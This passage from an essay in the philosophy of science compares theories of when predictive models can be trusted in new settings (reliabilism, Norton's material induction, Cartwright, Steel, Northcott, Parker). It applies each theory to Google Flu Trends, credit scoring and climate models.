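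The main objection to reliabilism is that a process has no single degree of reliability, because the figure depends on which cases one counts. Suppose a model has been right in 915 of 1,000 past cases. Of those cases, 100 came from small hospitals, and the model was right in only 60 of them. Twenty of those 100 involved a newer scanner, and it was right in 18. For a new patient at a small hospital with a newer scanner, the model's reliability could be given as 91.5%, 60% or 90%, and the record alone does not determine which figure applies.

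Reliabilists can reply that the choice of a class of cases is rarely arbitrary in practice. Durán accepts that an algorithm may be reliable only locally, and cites IBM's Watson for Oncology, a system for recommending cancer treatments. In South Korea and Denmark, only a fraction of its outputs matched or came close to the local doctors' best judgment, though he adds that reports had found many of IBM's claims for it exaggerated in the first place. The reply is sound, but to pick the right class of cases, a user who needs no insight into the model must still know which differences between hospitals matter.

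### Facts that license an inference

In *A Material Theory of Induction*, the philosopher of science John Norton argues that facts about each subject, rather than any universal rule, justify inferences from past cases to new ones. A chemist who has melted a few samples of bismuth at 271°C can conclude that all bismuth melts at that temperature, because samples of one element generally agree in such properties. A few samples of wax would not justify a similar conclusion, because many different mixtures are called wax.

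So a short record can be enough if the licensing fact is secure, but even a long one can be worthless otherwise. Norton advises controlling the risk by investigating the evidence for that fact. A lender that used payment histories relied on "current" meaning that the borrower was paying. The CARES Act, whose text was public, made this false for many accounts.

Evidence for a fact that licenses an inductive inference usually comes from past experience too. Norton accepts this, and holds that the problem of justifying induction then becomes the ordinary problem of justifying particular facts. That seems to help someone who has to act, because a lender can find out what "current" means this year but cannot investigate whether the future will resemble the past.

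*The Facts of the Matter*, a reply to Norton, makes the different objection that central disputes about induction depend on judgments about its proper standards and aims, not on material facts. Two health officials might agree on all the facts about flu and web searches and still disagree about using Flu Trends because one minds false alarms more. They can use the facts to estimate how large the error is likely to be, but not to decide how much error to accept.

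### Mechanisms and supporting conditions

The philosophers Nancy Cartwright and Daniel Steel have written about extrapolation, which means applying a finding from one population to another. Cartwright and Jeremy Hardie's *Evidence-Based Policy* (2012) discusses the example of class sizes. In a Tennessee experiment in the 1980s, children in smaller classes learned more. When California cut class sizes across the state in the 1990s, it had to hire many less qualified teachers and use rooms meant for other purposes, and the gains were hard to find. Small classes had worked in Tennessee together with good teachers and enough space. Cartwright recommends that anyone applying a result elsewhere first list the conditions that supported it and check that they hold in the new place.

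Steel's *Across the Boundaries* (2008) addresses a circularity in applying old results to a new population. If we must first know that the new population is like the old one in every relevant respect, we have to know so much about it that we no longer need the old results. Steel proposes working out the mechanism in the familiar population and then comparing only the stages at which the two populations are likely to differ.

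But many useful models have no known mechanism. *When are Purely Predictive Models Best?* (Northcott 2017) gives the example of websites that combined opinion polls before the 2012 US presidential election. Several correctly predicted the winner in every state and in Washington, D.C., and came within a few tenths of a percentage point of Barack Obama's national vote share. They used no theory of why people vote as they do. Political scientists' models based on general causes, such as economic growth, missed the incumbent party's vote share by two to three points on average at best. By far the most heavily weighted of those models included the president's approval rating, which is itself a poll result.

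This is good evidence that prediction does not require a mechanism. But Northcott concedes that such successes are hard to generalize, and the polls had an advantage over most of the models in earlier sections. Pollsters extrapolate very little because they interview the voters whose behavior they want to predict. They do use earlier elections to estimate who will turn out, and they reweight the answers accordingly. Northcott traces the polling errors in Britain's 2015 and 2017 elections to this reweighting. A user without a mechanism can therefore do well as long as fresh data from the new setting keep arriving.

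In a later book, Northcott describes relations as stable or fragile. His example in *Chapter 1, Introduction* is a car radiator that cracks on a cold night. If water and cold always crack radiators, a mechanic can diagnose the fault at once. The link between cold nights and cracked radiators becomes fragile, meaning that it holds unpredictably, if some owners add antifreeze, some radiators can flex, and it takes a long investigation to find out which. Ice still expands, but the mechanic must investigate every car afresh. Northcott sees this as his main difference from Cartwright, whose account rests on stable causal capacities.

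Northcott (2019), in *Big data and prediction*, looked at elections, the weather, GDP and the results of interventions suggested by economic experiments. He found that big data methods had improved predictions in these cases to a limited extent or not at all, and he expected little more in future. He argued that bigger datasets do not remove the difficulty, because algorithms need stable correlations to learn from. For the weather, his forecast has proved too pessimistic. In 2023 Google DeepMind's GraphCast, which had learned from about four decades of past weather, beat the leading physics-based forecasts on about 90% of the measures its developers compared. That success still fits his explanation, because the physics of the atmosphere stays the same from year to year, unlike the habits of voters.

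### Adequacy for a purpose

Wendy Parker, a philosopher who studies climate models, argued in a 2020 paper that evaluators should ask whether a model is adequate for a particular purpose, given who will use it, how, and in what circumstances. A credit score that is adequate for ranking applicants can still be inadequate for setting reserves. Discussing the pneumonia models that rated asthma patients as low-risk, Durán makes the related point that doctors assume a risk score compares patients who receive the same care.

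Parker's view explains why "validated" means little by itself. Checks for change are still needed, because a model that was adequate for a purpose last year may not be adequate for it this year.

Engineers who validate simulations have a similar requirement. According to Durán and Formanek, these engineers compare the model's output with measurements, extend the model to the conditions of its intended use, and decide whether its estimated accuracy there is good enough. Extending the model is the risky step, particularly for a model tuned to past data.

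Climate science has a well-known case. The Earth's past warming depends on how strongly the climate responds to heating and on how much extra heating there has been. Neither is known exactly, partly because some pollution cools the planet by an uncertain amount. In the invented example below, two models make opposite errors and match past warming equally well.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
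| Warming per unit of heating | 0.4°C | 0.8°C |
| Heating so far | 2 units | 1 unit |
| Warming so far | 0.8°C | 0.8°C |
| Heating after 3 more units | 5 units | 4 units |
| Total warming by then | 2.0°C | 3.2°C |

In 2007 the climate scientist Jeffrey Kiehl found that climate models that warmed more for a given amount of heating tended to assume less past heating, so models with different projections gave similar results for the twentieth century. A good fit to the past may mean only that two errors have canceled out. By Zillow's own account, its overlays similarly canceled the lag in its algorithm until price growth slowed.

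Comparing differently built models can expose some of these errors. Durán and Formanek describe a study in which Ajelli and colleagues simulated an epidemic in Italy in two ways, once by following individual people and once by dividing the population into a grid. The two simulations gave very similar peak times, but the share of the population infected was larger in the grid version, by 5% to 10%. Both simulations started from the same initial conditions, so comparing them could not show whether those conditions were correct.

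### What each would have advised on August 20, 2011

The revised Google Flu Trends model had done well since the failure of 2009, but it then began two years of overestimates. Before they began, Google had announced in June 2011 that it was suggesting related searches.

A reliabilist who looked only at results would have told health officials to keep using the estimates and to be careful in a pandemic. That advice was wrong for the next 108 weeks. Durán's fuller criteria would have raised more doubts, because the developers had chosen the queries by their fit to the data rather than from a theory of flu, outsiders could not inspect the list, and nobody had refitted the model since 2009. But the queries had been chosen the same way and kept secret in the seasons when the estimates were accurate, so neither fact gave a reason to expect trouble that autumn in particular.

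Norton would have asked which fact justified inferring flu levels from searches. Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues later identified it in *The Parable of Google Flu* (2014), in a passage that appears in LSE lecture slides (2015). The model assumed that search volumes were "statically related" to events outside Google, although Google itself influences what people search for. The June announcement was direct evidence against that assumption. Norton would have advised distrusting the estimates until Google had counted how many flu searches came from its own suggestions.

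Nobody has proved that the suggestions caused the overestimates, although the "Forecasting and nowcasting" section of the textbook *Bit by Bit* states that they did. Officials had reason to check even without proof. The main problem with the advice is that someone who investigated every change to Google's search service would have done a lot of work only to find that most of the changes did not matter.

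Steel's method would have left fewer steps to check. Between an infection and Google's count of searches, a person has to feel ill, decide to look something up, and type or click on a query. Google had just redesigned the last step, so that was the one to compare with 2009, but only Google had the data to do it. Cartwright would presumably have told everyone else that they could not confirm a condition the estimates depended on.

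Parker would have asked what officials wanted the Google Flu Trends estimates for. The estimates had followed the rise and fall of a flu season well, but the 2010 comparison by Goel and colleagues had shown that they added little to what officials could work out from the CDC's two-week-old reports. That would have been a reason to use the estimates only in combination with those reports.

Combining the two sources was the easiest of these recommendations to follow and the most likely to work, because nobody had to guess what would go wrong. The CDC's figures would have moved the estimates closer to the truth whether the error came from suggested searches, news coverage or something else. This was possible only because those figures arrived within two weeks. A lender that waits two years for its outcomes has nothing comparable to combine with a credit score, so it has to follow Norton's recommendation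 to find out which facts the score depends on and check whether they are still true.
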